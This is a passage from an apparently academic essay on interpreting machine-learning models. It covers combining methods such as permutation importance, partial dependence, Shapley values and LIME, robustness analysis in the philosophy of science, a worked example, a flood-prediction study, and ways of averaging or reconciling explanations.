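Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, give a more direct reason to use several methods. They suggest that interpretability concerns understanding a subject as a whole, which includes answering several types of question, not only "Why did this happen?" If that is right, a method that answers one question perfectly still cannot provide understanding of a model. They add that people care about different questions, but that whether an explanation has addressed a given question is an objective matter.

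### Can a partly false explanation help?

Many interpretation methods simplify the model, and some of what they imply is false. For example, LIME's linear formula gave 2.22 at an input where the model returns 2. Beisbart and Räz describe the resulting dilemma: a true account of a deep network is too complicated to use, which leaves only false accounts, and it is puzzling how those could help anyone understand the network.

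Philosophers disagree about how to resolve this. Elgin holds that simplified models can provide understanding despite containing falsehoods. Lawler replies that the falsehoods help people reach understanding without being part of it. Kvanvig points out that a person can use a false model without believing anything false, provided they know where it is wrong. Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true while allowing understanding to rest on idealised models. They acknowledge that this fails if understanding simply means knowing an explanation.

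Kvanvig's point best fits the argument that methods complement one another, because a second method can show where the first goes wrong. A user who compares LIME's formula with the model's outputs learns how far from x the formula holds, and can then rely on it within that range. Oh (2024) similarly argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations can support scientific understanding if researchers state their limits and test what follows from them. Oh admits to having no measurable standard for how tight those limits should be, which makes it hard to say when an approximation is too poor to use.

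The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. The marginal Shapley value of X2 at our x is exactly −1.5. Reporting that number is accurate but incomplete, and people draw false conclusions from it. For results of this kind, a second method only has to prevent those conclusions, because the result itself contains no error to correct.

### Information and prediction

One part of understanding is easy to measure: how well a person can predict what the model will do. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much a further method can improve such predictions. It applies to models that answer yes or no:

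0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Y is the model's answer to a new input X. D is a record of its answers to earlier inputs, V is its own account of its reasons, and W is the output of the further method. A is the best accuracy achievable when predicting Y from X and the listed information. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X.

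The lower limit is 0 because a person can always ignore W. The reasoning behind the upper limit has three steps:

1. The best prediction is whichever answer is more probable, given what the person knows.
2. W can improve accuracy only by changing those probabilities, and the gain cannot exceed the average size of the change.
3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the size of the change by the amount of information in W.

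If W adds no information to D, V and X, the gain in accuracy is 0. Otherwise, the formula allows a large gain even when W adds little information. For example, if W adds 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information needed to settle a fair coin toss, the formula allows accuracy to rise by up to √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The actual gain may be much smaller.

The value of adding a method depends on what the user already has. An internal method adds little when a model's explanation of its rule is already truthful, which is why Zhong and colleagues controlled how truthful each model's explanations were in their experiment. Likewise, partial dependence adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who has all the ICE curves. Real people reason imperfectly, so a redundant chart may help them because it is easier to read, and an informative one may not help because they misread it.

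Predicting a model's outputs is also not enough to understand it, though Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that it is necessary. Anyone who can run a model can predict its answer to a new input perfectly, so if understanding were only prediction, no interpretation method could offer them anything. Laura could run her network as often as she liked and still did not understand it. Similarly, someone who predicts networks A and B perfectly still doesn't know what would happen if an engineer disabled one of their units.

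A better test is whether a person can predict the model's behaviour without running it. Even this test mostly covers intelligibility and empirical accuracy, two of the five criteria.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Corroboration has a longer history in the philosophy of science, where people call it robustness analysis. Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifying assumptions. If the models lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

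One of his examples was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. This claim is supported by a model with two kinds of environment, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that includes simple genetics. Another claim, that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average, follows from a standard growth equation, but adding a term for outside predators can reverse it.

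The philosopher William Wimsatt later described robustness as a general way to separate the real from the illusory. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, were not persuaded. As Weisberg (2005) reconstructs their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, if we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Since biologists' models are all idealised, agreement appears to be useless where Levins wanted to use it.

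Levins replied that a model is usually partly true, not simply true or false. The models share a part C, differ in parts V1, V2 and so on, and have a common result R. If C implies R when combined with each of the variations, and the variations cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. Agreement among the models therefore shows that R comes from C, but showing that C is true takes observation. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* adds that agreement can still strengthen the case for R, because evidence for C then supports R more firmly.

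Weisberg's example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, the pesticide leaves relatively more prey. The same happens in a model where limited resources cap the number of prey, and in one where predators also stop hunting when they are full. But the simplest model also predicts that the populations will rise and fall forever, and this prediction disappears when we add the cap. Weisberg stresses that the models must be diverse enough for their agreement to be meaningful. In *Robust!*, however, Houkes and Vaesen warn that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models.

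For interpretation methods, we would like C to contain only the trained model, so that any shared result must come from it. The trouble is that methods can share other things too, such as extrapolation. Recall the faulty model that follows the running example's formula but predicts 10 too high whenever X4 is more than three standard deviations from its mean for the given X3. Take the case (1, −1, 1, 2.5), which is quite ordinary. The model handles it correctly and returns 3. Here is what several methods find for X3:

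| Method | Correct formula | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve: change in prediction from X3 = −1 to X3 = +1 | 2 | −8 |
| Full effect, with X3 drawn at random | 1 | −4 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1 | −1.1 |
| Full effect, with X3 drawn to fit the other features | 0.01 | −0.05 |

For the faulty model, the ICE curve, the random draw and the Shapley value all suggest that X3 = +1 lowers the prediction. All three results are negative only because of the pair X3 = −1 and X4 = 2.5, which almost never occurs and which the model gets wrong, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it may appear. In Levins's terms, the improbable pair has become part of C. The method that draws X3 to fit the other features almost never uses that pair and finds almost no effect.

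In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach proposes that a new method adds support for a result if it rules out another explanation of the result so far. He argues that statistical independence of errors, a common criterion for how different methods should be, doesn't capture the kind of diversity scientists need. His *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* develops a general account based on elimination, though Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, finds limits to it when the agreement is between models.

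Elimination works well on the faulty model. The ICE curve leaves an analyst with two possible explanations of the negative result. Either X3 really works that way in realistic cases, or the method has queried the model on an unrealistic case. The marginal Shapley value is consistent with both explanations, so it adds almost nothing. The analyst can tell them apart by using a method that avoids unrealistic cases.

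### Objections and replies

**Having more methods makes it easier for people to choose the answer they like.** A lender who wants to show that X2 did no harm to our applicant can present its flat partial dependence curve and leave out the Shapley value. Now suppose the lender's model relies on a forbidden feature, and each of six methods has an independent 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, so the lender will probably have a reassuring result to show.

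An honest auditor can use the same six methods to the opposite effect. If the auditor investigates every alarm, the feature goes undetected only when all six methods miss it, which happens less than once in 10,000 times. Real methods share flaws, so they would all miss it more often than that. Investigating every alarm would also lead to more false alarms. Still, the harm comes from selective reporting, and auditors can prevent most of it by choosing the question and methods beforehand and publishing every result.

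Honest users can also favour explanations that confirm what they already believe. Ghassemi and colleagues raised this worry about medical AI. Oh replies that human experts have the same bias, which is true but doesn't reduce the bias. Oh also suggests testing explanations systematically, which is more helpful.

**Using several methods overloads the reader.** Six methods applied to 17 features produce 102 numbers for one prediction. Adding methods can therefore make an explanation harder to understand even when it makes it more accurate, and it gives the user more chances to confuse one question with another. The argument that methods complement one another supports adding a method only if it answers a question that the user has and that earlier results left open. For someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher X4 would help, a single ICE curve may be enough. The objection is a decisive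 reason not to run every method in a software package and hand over all the charts.

One objection to combining interpretation methods is that an interpretable model would make them unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build readable models for important decisions. Beisbart and Räz quote her warning that explanations of black boxes "are often not reliable, and can be misleading." The objection is strong where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, because the applicant can see the actual rule and no one has to check whether an explanation is faithful to it.

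Oh replies that a readable model is also only an approximation, since it approximates the world. This may reassure a scientist who wants to learn about the world. It doesn't answer the applicant, who is asking about the decision, because a readable model shows exactly how the decision was made.

A better reply is that readable models need several methods too. Räz points out that people can understand a linear model by picturing it as a flat surface, reading its weights, using the fact that its contributions add up, or relying on its having the same slope everywhere. People understand small decision trees in other ways, and both kinds of model become harder to follow as the number of features grows. The running example is about as readable as a model can be, but its formula doesn't show that X1 accounts for 41% of the variance, or that learning X3 = +1 raises the expected prediction by 3,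 because those facts also depend on the population. Readability removes the problem of faithfulness, but people still have different questions about the model.

Many people also cannot choose which model they interpret. An auditor has to examine whatever model a lender uses, and nobody has a short formula that can do what a large language model does.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is not a problem in its own right, because people want it for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a model or removing bias. We can describe those goals without mentioning interpretability, so in her view we should pursue them directly. For instance, to find out whether a model discriminates by sex, an auditor could compare its decisions for similar men and women without using attributions.

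Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick. Understanding may be valuable for its own sake, and even if it isn't, it may help with nearly every other goal. Direct tests also have a practical limit, because someone has to think of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, tested whether a classifier recognised horses by a source tag only after noticing the tag in the explanations. Krishnan's advice works well for checking faults that people already suspect, but a varied set of methods is more useful for finding faults that no one suspected.

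## Reading several methods together: a worked example

Suppose an analyst can run the model from the running example on any input and has plenty of cases with known outcomes, but can't see its formula. The model predicts well, with an average squared error of 1, compared with 23 for guessing the average outcome every time. The analyst wants to find out how it makes its predictions.

### One method at a time

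She begins with permutation importance, which gives 18 each for X1 and X2, 16 for X4 and 2 for X3. The model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on X1, X2 and X4. She doesn't yet know whether they raise or lower the prediction, or whether they act separately.

If she stopped here, she might wrongly report that X1 and X2 have the strongest association with the outcome. X2 has no association with it, because the outcome has exactly the same distribution when X2 = +1 as when X2 = −1. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives a simpler case, in which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but shuffling either one's values ruins a perfect model's predictions. A non-zero permutation score does guarantee an association if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome. X1 and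 X2 don't meet this condition because, although they are independent overall, they usually have the same sign in cases with a high outcome.

Next she plots partial dependence. The curves for X1 and X2 are flat, while those for X3 and X4 have slopes of 1 and 2. This plot alone would suggest that the model does not use X1 or X2.

Together, the two results show that the effect of X1 depends on some other feature, which neither result shows alone. If the prediction were the sum of a part that depends only on X1 and a part that doesn't involve X1, the partial dependence curve would trace the first part. A flat curve would mean that this part was constant, so shuffling X1 would change nothing. But shuffling X1 raises the error by 18, so the prediction can't be such a sum. The same argument applies to X2. The equal scores of X1 and X2 suggest that they interact with each other, but X1 might instead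 interact with X3, and X2 with X4.

She therefore draws the individual curves for X1. They are straight lines, half with a slope of +3 and half with a slope of −3. Splitting the cases by X3 or X4 leaves both slopes in each group. Splitting them by X2 separates the slopes, since all the lines have a slope of +3 when X2 = +1 and −3 when X2 = −1. If she had drawn only the curve for x = (1, −1, 1, 2), she might have concluded that a higher X1 always lowers the prediction.

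The individual curves for X3 all have a slope of 1, and those for X4 a slope of 2, so neither feature interacts with anything. She can now write the formula as 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, and checking a single prediction confirms it needs no constant. She knows the formula only for X2 = ±1, because X2 has no other values in the data. A trained network with dozens of features would rarely be this easy to interpret, because its curves would bend and its interactions would overlap.

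The formula still doesn't describe which feature values occur together. When she redraws each feature's values to fit the others, the scores for X1 and X2 stay at 18, but X4 falls from 16 to 8 and X3 from 2 to 0.9. These scores fall because X3 and X4 share information with other features. The individual curves stayed straight and parallel even for improbable pairs of X3 and X4, so faulty predictions for unrealistic inputs can't have inflated the plain scores. Because the slopes for X3 and X4 are constant, she can also calculate from the drops that the other features can predict half the variance of X4 and about 55% of the variance of X3.

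To find out which features overlap with X4, she resamples X4 conditional on only some of the other features, a variant called relative feature importance. Conditioning on X1 and X2 leaves the score at 16, while conditioning on X3 alone lowers it to 8. She could have found the overlap faster with a table of correlations, but it would not have shown how much the model gains from what X4 adds to X3.

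Shuffling X3 and X4 together raises the error by 26, compared with 18 for X1 and X2 together, but the conditional scores alone could suggest that X3 and X4 contribute much less than X1 and X2. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* recommends scoring groups of features for this reason. Retraining without one feature at a time has the same weakness. When Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye simulated pairs of near-duplicate features in *Null importance* (2026), this method gave little importance to any of them, and estimation error gave irrelevant features scores of a similar size.

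### A procedure

The analyst made progress by choosing each method to answer a question that the earlier results had left open. The first step in doing this deliberately is to state the question precisely. Suppose X2 is a protected attribute, such as sex, and a regulator asks whether it is irrelevant to the model's decisions. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different meanings of "irrelevant". The running example satisfies one of these definitions, demographic parity, because predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Yet changing X2 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction for our x from 2 to 8.

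Questions about the outcome also need to be kept separate. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers who might ask any of three questions, and emphasizes that no single score can answer more than one of them.

| The doctor's question | Suitable method | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this biomarker associated with the disease? | Train a model on it alone and see how much the error falls | 0, 0, 9 and 12.55 for X1 to X4 |
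| Does it add anything to all the others? | Conditional permutation, or retraining without it | 18, 18, 0.9 and 8 by conditional permutation |
| Does it add anything to a chosen few? | Relative feature importance | For X4: 8 given X3, 16 given X1 and X2 |

A feature with a score of 0 can still be related to the outcome. X1 scores 0 because the best prediction under squared error is the average outcome, and X1 alone does not help predict that average. But outcomes vary more when X1 is far from 0, so X1 and the outcome are not independent.

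After stating the question, the analyst should choose how to replace a feature and which behaviour to measure. Plain permutation suits an engineer worried about a failing sensor, and conditional permutation suits a scientist studying the outcome.

The analyst next picks methods that each discard different information, such as permutation importance, partial dependence and individual curves. All three use only the program's outputs, so the analyst also needs a method that examines its internal steps if those steps matter.

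Before comparing two results, she should check that they measure the same quantity, because methods with the same name can measure different things. *LUCID* (2026), for example, defines permutation importance as the average change in the prediction, not the rise in error. For the spurious feature X5, the rise in squared error is 0, but the average squared change in the prediction is 8. Raskutti and colleagues advise against swapping methods or benchmarking them against each other unless they are known to target the same kind of relevance.

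Disagreements that remain need investigation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, proposes this order for attributions:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how they replace absent features and which baselines they use.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
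4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these checks explains the difference.

The third check would explain, for example, why integrated gradients with only 20 points give X1 an attribution of −1.575 instead of −1.5.

Disagreement between methods can also reveal a peculiarity of the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* describes a simulation with two nearly identical features that had nothing to do with the outcome. A linear regression gave one a coefficient of 0.36 and the other −0.36, so their effects cancelled in real data. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation and made both look important. Conditional permutation correctly gave them no importance. An auditor would want to know about the cancellation, but it is not evidence about the outcome.

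### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. It is not an agreed standard, and it covers only attributions for single predictions, so permutation scores and partial dependence fall outside it. This is how an analyst could complete it for the Shapley values (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The running example; its prediction of 2 at x = (1, −1, 1, 2) |
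| Features and display | Four separate features; signed values, not rescaled |
| Baseline | The whole population, with an average prediction of 0 |
| Treatment of absent features | Random draws that ignore the known features |
| Path or sampling | All 16 sets of features |
| Guaranteed properties | The values add up to 2; an unused feature gets 0 |
| Approximation | None |
| Sanity check | Random coefficients in place of 3, 1 and 2 change the values |
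| Faithfulness and stability | Drawing X1 at random moves the average prediction by 3, twice the size of its attribution; raising X1 by 0.1 changes its attribution by 0.15 |
| Known weaknesses | X1 and X2 interact; X3 and X4 have a correlation of 0.71 |

The entry on absent features removes an ambiguity, since X3 would get 1.52 instead of 1 under conditional masking. The sanity check is less informative, given the known problems with such tests. The checklist also has no item for the decision the attribution is meant to inform. Researchers could complete every row and still treat −1.5 as the effect of raising X1 by one unit. The survey reports this kind of mistake in published papers.

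### From the model to the world

So far the analyst has mostly learned about the model itself. Freiesleben and colleagues set out what must be true before a finding about a model also counts as a finding about the subject it models. It must be possible to answer the question using an ideal model, one with the smallest possible expected error, along with facts about how the features occur together if necessary. The trained model must be close to that ideal, the method must use realistic cases, and the analyst must state the uncertainty of the result.

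Laura's question about school grades meets the first condition, because averaging an ideal model's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade would answer it. She has few students at some grades, so she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points either way. Adding them is reasonable only if she is right about how much grades vary from day to day and from teacher to teacher.

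Her uncertainty has two sources. The curve would change a little if she averaged over different cases. The network itself would change if it were trained on a different sample, and this causes most of the uncertainty. The combined confidence bands assume that the learning algorithm is right on average over training samples, which nobody can test.

The analyst can check one of her findings against the data. Among real cases with X2 = +1, a line fitted to the outcome using X1 should have a slope of about 3, and among cases with X2 = −1 a slope of about −3. This check doesn't use the model, though she might never have thought of splitting the data by X2 without it. A similar check for X3 would not reproduce the model's slope. Changing X3 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 2, but real cases with X3 = +1 have outcomes that are 6 higher on average than those with X3 = −1, because their X4 tends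 to be higher too.

Neither figure is necessarily the effect of intervening on X3. Suppose the formula describes how the outcome is actually produced. If X3 also causes X4, changing X3 from −1 to +1 would raise the outcome by 6 on average. If something else causes both X3 and X4, the same change would raise the outcome by only 2. The data and the model would be identical in both cases, so no interpretation method could distinguish them. Freiesleben and colleagues note that partial dependence can equal a causal effect, but only with a near-ideal model and the right set of other features, a set that someone has to justify from knowledge of the causes.

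### Flood prediction

In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) studied winter floods in 134 British river catchments with little human disturbance. They trained random forests to estimate the size of each flood and explained the models with SHAP. They added features in groups: location, weather patterns, catchment characteristics, the day's rainfall and temperature, and rainfall on earlier days. With seven feature sets, each used for the whole country and for eight regions, they could compare 63 models instead of interpreting one final model.

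Across the country, the most important features included a catchment's aridity and rainfall on the day of the flood, but the rankings differed between regions. In *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a July 2026 post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Ford recalls that the most important features could also change with the set of predictors or the interpretation method. She concludes that feature importance is evidence about a model under a specific setup and does not directly explain real floods. For example, latitude and longitude can help a model recognise regional patterns even though they do not cause floods.

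Some of the conditions for a finding about the world hold better than others. The researchers trained every model on floods before 2011 and tested it on floods from 2011 to 2021, so an improvement in accuracy on the test floods is evidence of a real association. A comparison of regional rankings is weaker evidence if it uses the seventh feature set, because the researchers removed overlapping features from that set separately for each sample, whereas the first six sets contain the same features everywhere. These models can't show whether a feature physically causes floods, however accurate they are.

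The result for weather patterns, which are 30 standard types of air-pressure map, also depends on the exact question. Patterns with low-pressure systems often coincided with floods but added very little to the estimates of flood size. The data contained only floods, so the patterns may still help predict whether a flood will happen. A low score in a model that already includes rainfall also doesn't rule out a causal role. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a cause can add no information once a model includes the intermediate step through which it acts, and a weather pattern may cause a flood by bringing rain. A forecaster working several days ahead doesn't yet know the rainfall, and weather patterns are often easier to predict. For that forecaster, the relevant comparison is between the models with and without weather patterns that exclude rainfall.

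## Averaging several methods into one score

An analyst with six conflicting explanations of a prediction can average them into one. As with repeated measurements, averaging cancels some of the errors, but only if the methods all measure the same quantity.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Different methods return numbers of very different sizes. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) gives the example of SmoothGrad, whose values are often close to zero, and PolyCAM, another heatmap method with much larger values. PolyCAM would dominate an average of the two. Analysts therefore rescale the scores first, usually in one of these ways:

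- **Dividing by the sum of the absolute values** keeps the signs but can create disagreement. At x = (1, −1, 1, 2), gradient times input is (−3, −3, 1, 4) and the Shapley values are (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4), so both give X4 a score of 4. The absolute values add up to 11 and 8, so the rescaled scores for X4 are 0.36 and 0.50.
- **Min-max scaling** sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. If we apply it to the absolute Shapley values, X3 gets 0, although it adds 1 to the prediction.
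- **Standardising** subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) warns that this can change signs. At (1, 1, 1, 2) the Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 4. Subtracting their mean of 2 makes the first three negative, although all three features raise the prediction.
- **Ranking** avoids the problem of scale but discards the sizes of the effects.

The simplest next step is to give every method equal weight. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) instead gives more weight to methods that agree with the rest. This is risky when most of the methods share a flaw. In the earlier example of a faulty model, the three methods misled by an improbable input agreed with one another, so the method that avoided that input would probably have received the least weight.

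### Why an average can help

Let t be the correct attribution, eⱼ the attribution from method j, and m the average over J methods. We can split each method's error into two parts:

eⱼ − t = (eⱼ − m) + (m − t)

Now square both sides and average over the methods. The cross term, 2·(eⱼ − m)·(m − t), averages to 0 because deviations from a mean add up to 0. Rearranging what is left gives

‖m − t‖² = (1/J) · Σ ‖eⱼ − t‖² − (1/J) · Σ ‖eⱼ − m‖²

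The squared error of the average equals the methods' mean squared error minus their spread. Rieger and Hansen (2019) use this result in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* to show that an average is at least as accurate as the typical method.

Suppose three programs estimate the Shapley value of X4 by random sampling. The correct value is 4, and they return 3, 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average 5.67. The average estimate is 5, and the mean squared deviation of the estimates from it is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or 4.67. The squared error of the average estimate is therefore 5.67 − 4.67 = 1.

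The average is much better than the typical program here, but worse than the second program, which was exactly right. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar bound and conclude that aggregating does better than using one method. Their proof supports this only for a typical method, not for the best one, so averaging is useful mainly to someone who cannot tell which method is best.

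### Shared errors and different targets

Suppose a fault common to all three programs adds 3 to every estimate, giving 6, 7 and 11. The spread is still 4.67, but the average is now 8 and its squared error is 16. Running more programs with the same fault would not remove the extra 3. The fault cannot be detected from the spread, which depends only on how far apart the estimates are.

The derivation also assumes that all the methods estimate the same t. Gradient times input and Shapley values measure different quantities, and in the running example both are calculated exactly, so averaging them has no random error to cancel. Their average is (−2.25, −2.25, 1, 4). The −2.25 for X1 is not what either method measures, and the four scores add up to 0.5, although the prediction is 2.

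If we take the Shapley values as t, the mean squared error of the two methods is 2.25 and their spread is 1.125, so the average has a squared error of 1.125. The formula is correct, and the average's error is lower than the two methods' mean error, but the Shapley values alone have an error of 0. Pratama and Tseng face the same difficulty in their loan study, where they average min-max scaled scores from SHAP and LIME, hoping to suppress each method's quirks. Some of what they average away may be a real difference in what the two methods measure.

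### Fitting the weights to a test

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, replace the unknown t with something measurable. They alter random parts of an input and record how much the model's output changes. The sum of an attribution's scores for the altered parts should predict that change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. For each input, Decker and colleagues choose the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimise the infidelity of the combined explanation.

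We can do this in the running example by setting every possible combination of features to 0, with each combination counting equally:

| Attribution at x = (1, −1, 1, 2) | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Shapley values | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.13 |
| Equal average | −2.25 | −2.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Fitted average | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |

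The best weights are one third for gradient times input and two thirds for the Shapley values. Both averages predict the results of this test better than either method alone, so averaging methods with different targets can still be useful for a purpose that neither method targets.

However, the weights depend on the test. If we set only one feature to 0 at a time, gradient times input is exactly right and gets all the weight. If we always set X1 and X2 to 0 together, the Shapley values are exactly right for that pair and get all the weight instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so the analyst still has to decide which test matters. The score of −2 is also not the effect of removing X1. Setting X1 to 0 changes the prediction from 2 to 5, which we could check by running the model once.

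### Tests on image classifiers

Rieger and Hansen averaged five gradient-based methods on five image-recognition networks. They divided each image into segments, replaced the segments with an uninformative substitute in the order of importance given by the explanation, and scored the explanation higher the faster the network's output fell. The plain average beat the best single method on four networks, by 0.5 to 3.3 points on scores of roughly 75 to 87, and tied with it on the fifth. The best single method differed between networks, so with the average, users didn't have to guess which one to use. In a different test, on small images of handwritten digits, the average did about as well as the best single method.

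Decker and colleagues got a less favourable result for plain averaging. They used 500 images, five networks and seven explanation methods. They fitted the weights on 50 random alterations of each image and tested them on 200 new ones. These are the infidelity scores:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Fitted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
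| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on every network, slightly on some and clearly on others. One reason may be that three of the seven methods multiply gradients by the input in some form. These three scored poorly and made up almost half of the average. The fitted average did 7 to 13% better than the best single method, and its advantage held for other ways of altering the images.

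Even so, the correlation between the changes the fitted explanations predicted and the actual changes was only 0.28 to 0.48. Decker and colleagues also acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the combination.

Averaging has a clearer effect on stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Rieger and Hansen altered images so that the explanation for each would resemble the explanation for a different image. The attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.54 for an average of three methods, and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. Bhatt and colleagues averaged Shapley values over similar cases instead of over methods, which reduced the typical change in an explanation from 0.16 to 0.07 on a data set about income.

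But a stable explanation may not be faithful, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable and useless. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of five networks in Decker and colleagues' tests, yet its explanations hardly changed when Adebayo's group randomized the weights. Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each involve a single feature, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads the credit equally over both.

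### Newer ways to combine explanations

Later work has mostly changed how the weights are chosen. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) score explanations from LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor on simplicity, faithfulness and stability, then turn the scores into weights and combine the rankings. Their main aim is for the combined explanation not to score worst on any of the three criteria. This is a modest aim, since a mediocre explanation could achieve it.

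*WISCA* (2025) gives more weight to explanations of reliable predictions, such as those the model makes with a probability of 0.99. The combined explanation describes the model best where the model is most reliable, so it may not suit an auditor looking for the causes of the model's mistakes. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses an averaged explanation to check whether people in different groups, such as Black women and white men, get equally stable explanations. If a lender gives applicants explanations from SHAP alone, those explanations may be more or less stable than the averaged ones.

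*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses averages over retrained models rather than over methods. These averages give stable rankings but tie correlated features, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a ranking describes what the learning algorithm tends to do, not how the model behind a particular decision works.

The regional approach of Herbinger and colleagues avoids averaging across methods altogether, so each number keeps its original meaning.

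### Training a model to produce agreement

Another approach is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train neural networks with a loss of the form

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · disagreement

The disagreement term falls as two explanations of the same prediction correlate more strongly in their values and rankings. A larger weight λ gives more priority to agreement. The two explanations are plain gradients and integrated gradients, because training requires differentiable methods.

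They tested this on three data sets, about bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On new house-price data, the two methods ordered 87% of feature pairs the same way after ordinary training and 96% after training for agreement. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks became less accurate as λ increased, but remained more accurate than linear models. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

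Agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because training makes the two methods agree whether they are right or wrong. The improvement for SmoothGrad and LIME is better evidence, because nobody trained the network to make those two agree. They may still share errors with the methods used in training.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the explanations had become meaningless by adding random features to the data. LIME put at least one of these among its top five features for 11.8% of electricity predictions after ordinary training, and 9.1% after training for agreement. Random guessing would have done so more than 98% of the time. The explanations therefore did not become arbitrary, but showing that they rank the real features correctly would require comparing them with the network's response to changes in those features.

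The explanations could also be faithful because the model has become simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks became closer to linear as λ increased. However, ordinary networks made similarly linear by another technique showed almost no improvement in agreement, so linearity alone cannot explain the agreement.

In the running example, a model trained for agreement might drop the interaction and become X3 + 2·X4. Gradient times input and Shapley values would then both give (0, 0, 1, 4) at our x. These attributions would be faithful to the new model, but its average squared error would be 10 instead of 1. Training for agreement can't help an auditor examining a model already in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that more agreement does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

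### Removing correlated features and weaker methods

Simplifying the data or dropping unreliable methods can also reduce disagreement. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) tried both on weather models in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*. Three logistic regressions used 113 features to predict whether a storm would bring hail, severe wind or a tornado. A random forest used 30 features to predict whether roads would freeze.

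The faithfulness test used 5,000 random subsets of the features for each problem, with a new model trained on each subset. For each method, the importance scores of the features in a subset were added up. If the method was faithful, subsets with higher totals should have produced better models. This tests whether the scores identify useful features, but it is a less direct test of what the original model relied on, because every subset has its own model.

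With all the features, SHAP, LIME and the regression coefficients were generally more faithful than the permutation methods as a group. Flora and colleagues attribute this to correlated features. They then cut the storm models to about 30 features or fewer and the road model to 11, with little loss of accuracy. With fewer features, traditional permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time, was the most faithful method overall. But it had already been reliable before the cut, especially for the road model. The weaker permutation methods included one that starts with every feature shuffled and restores them one at a time.

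Removing features also brought the rankings closer together. The researchers' measure of the spread among rankings fell from 30.14 to 2.82 for hail, and by a factor of two to three for the other three problems. Some of this decrease was inevitable, because ranks can't differ as much in a list of 30 features as in a longer one.

They next kept only the three most faithful methods for each problem and compared their spread with that of a typical set of three. With the original features, the spread was 80% smaller for hail and 32% smaller for tornadoes, but about the same for wind and road ice. With the reduced features, it was smaller for all four. Dropping less faithful methods can reduce the spread, though less consistently than removing correlated features.

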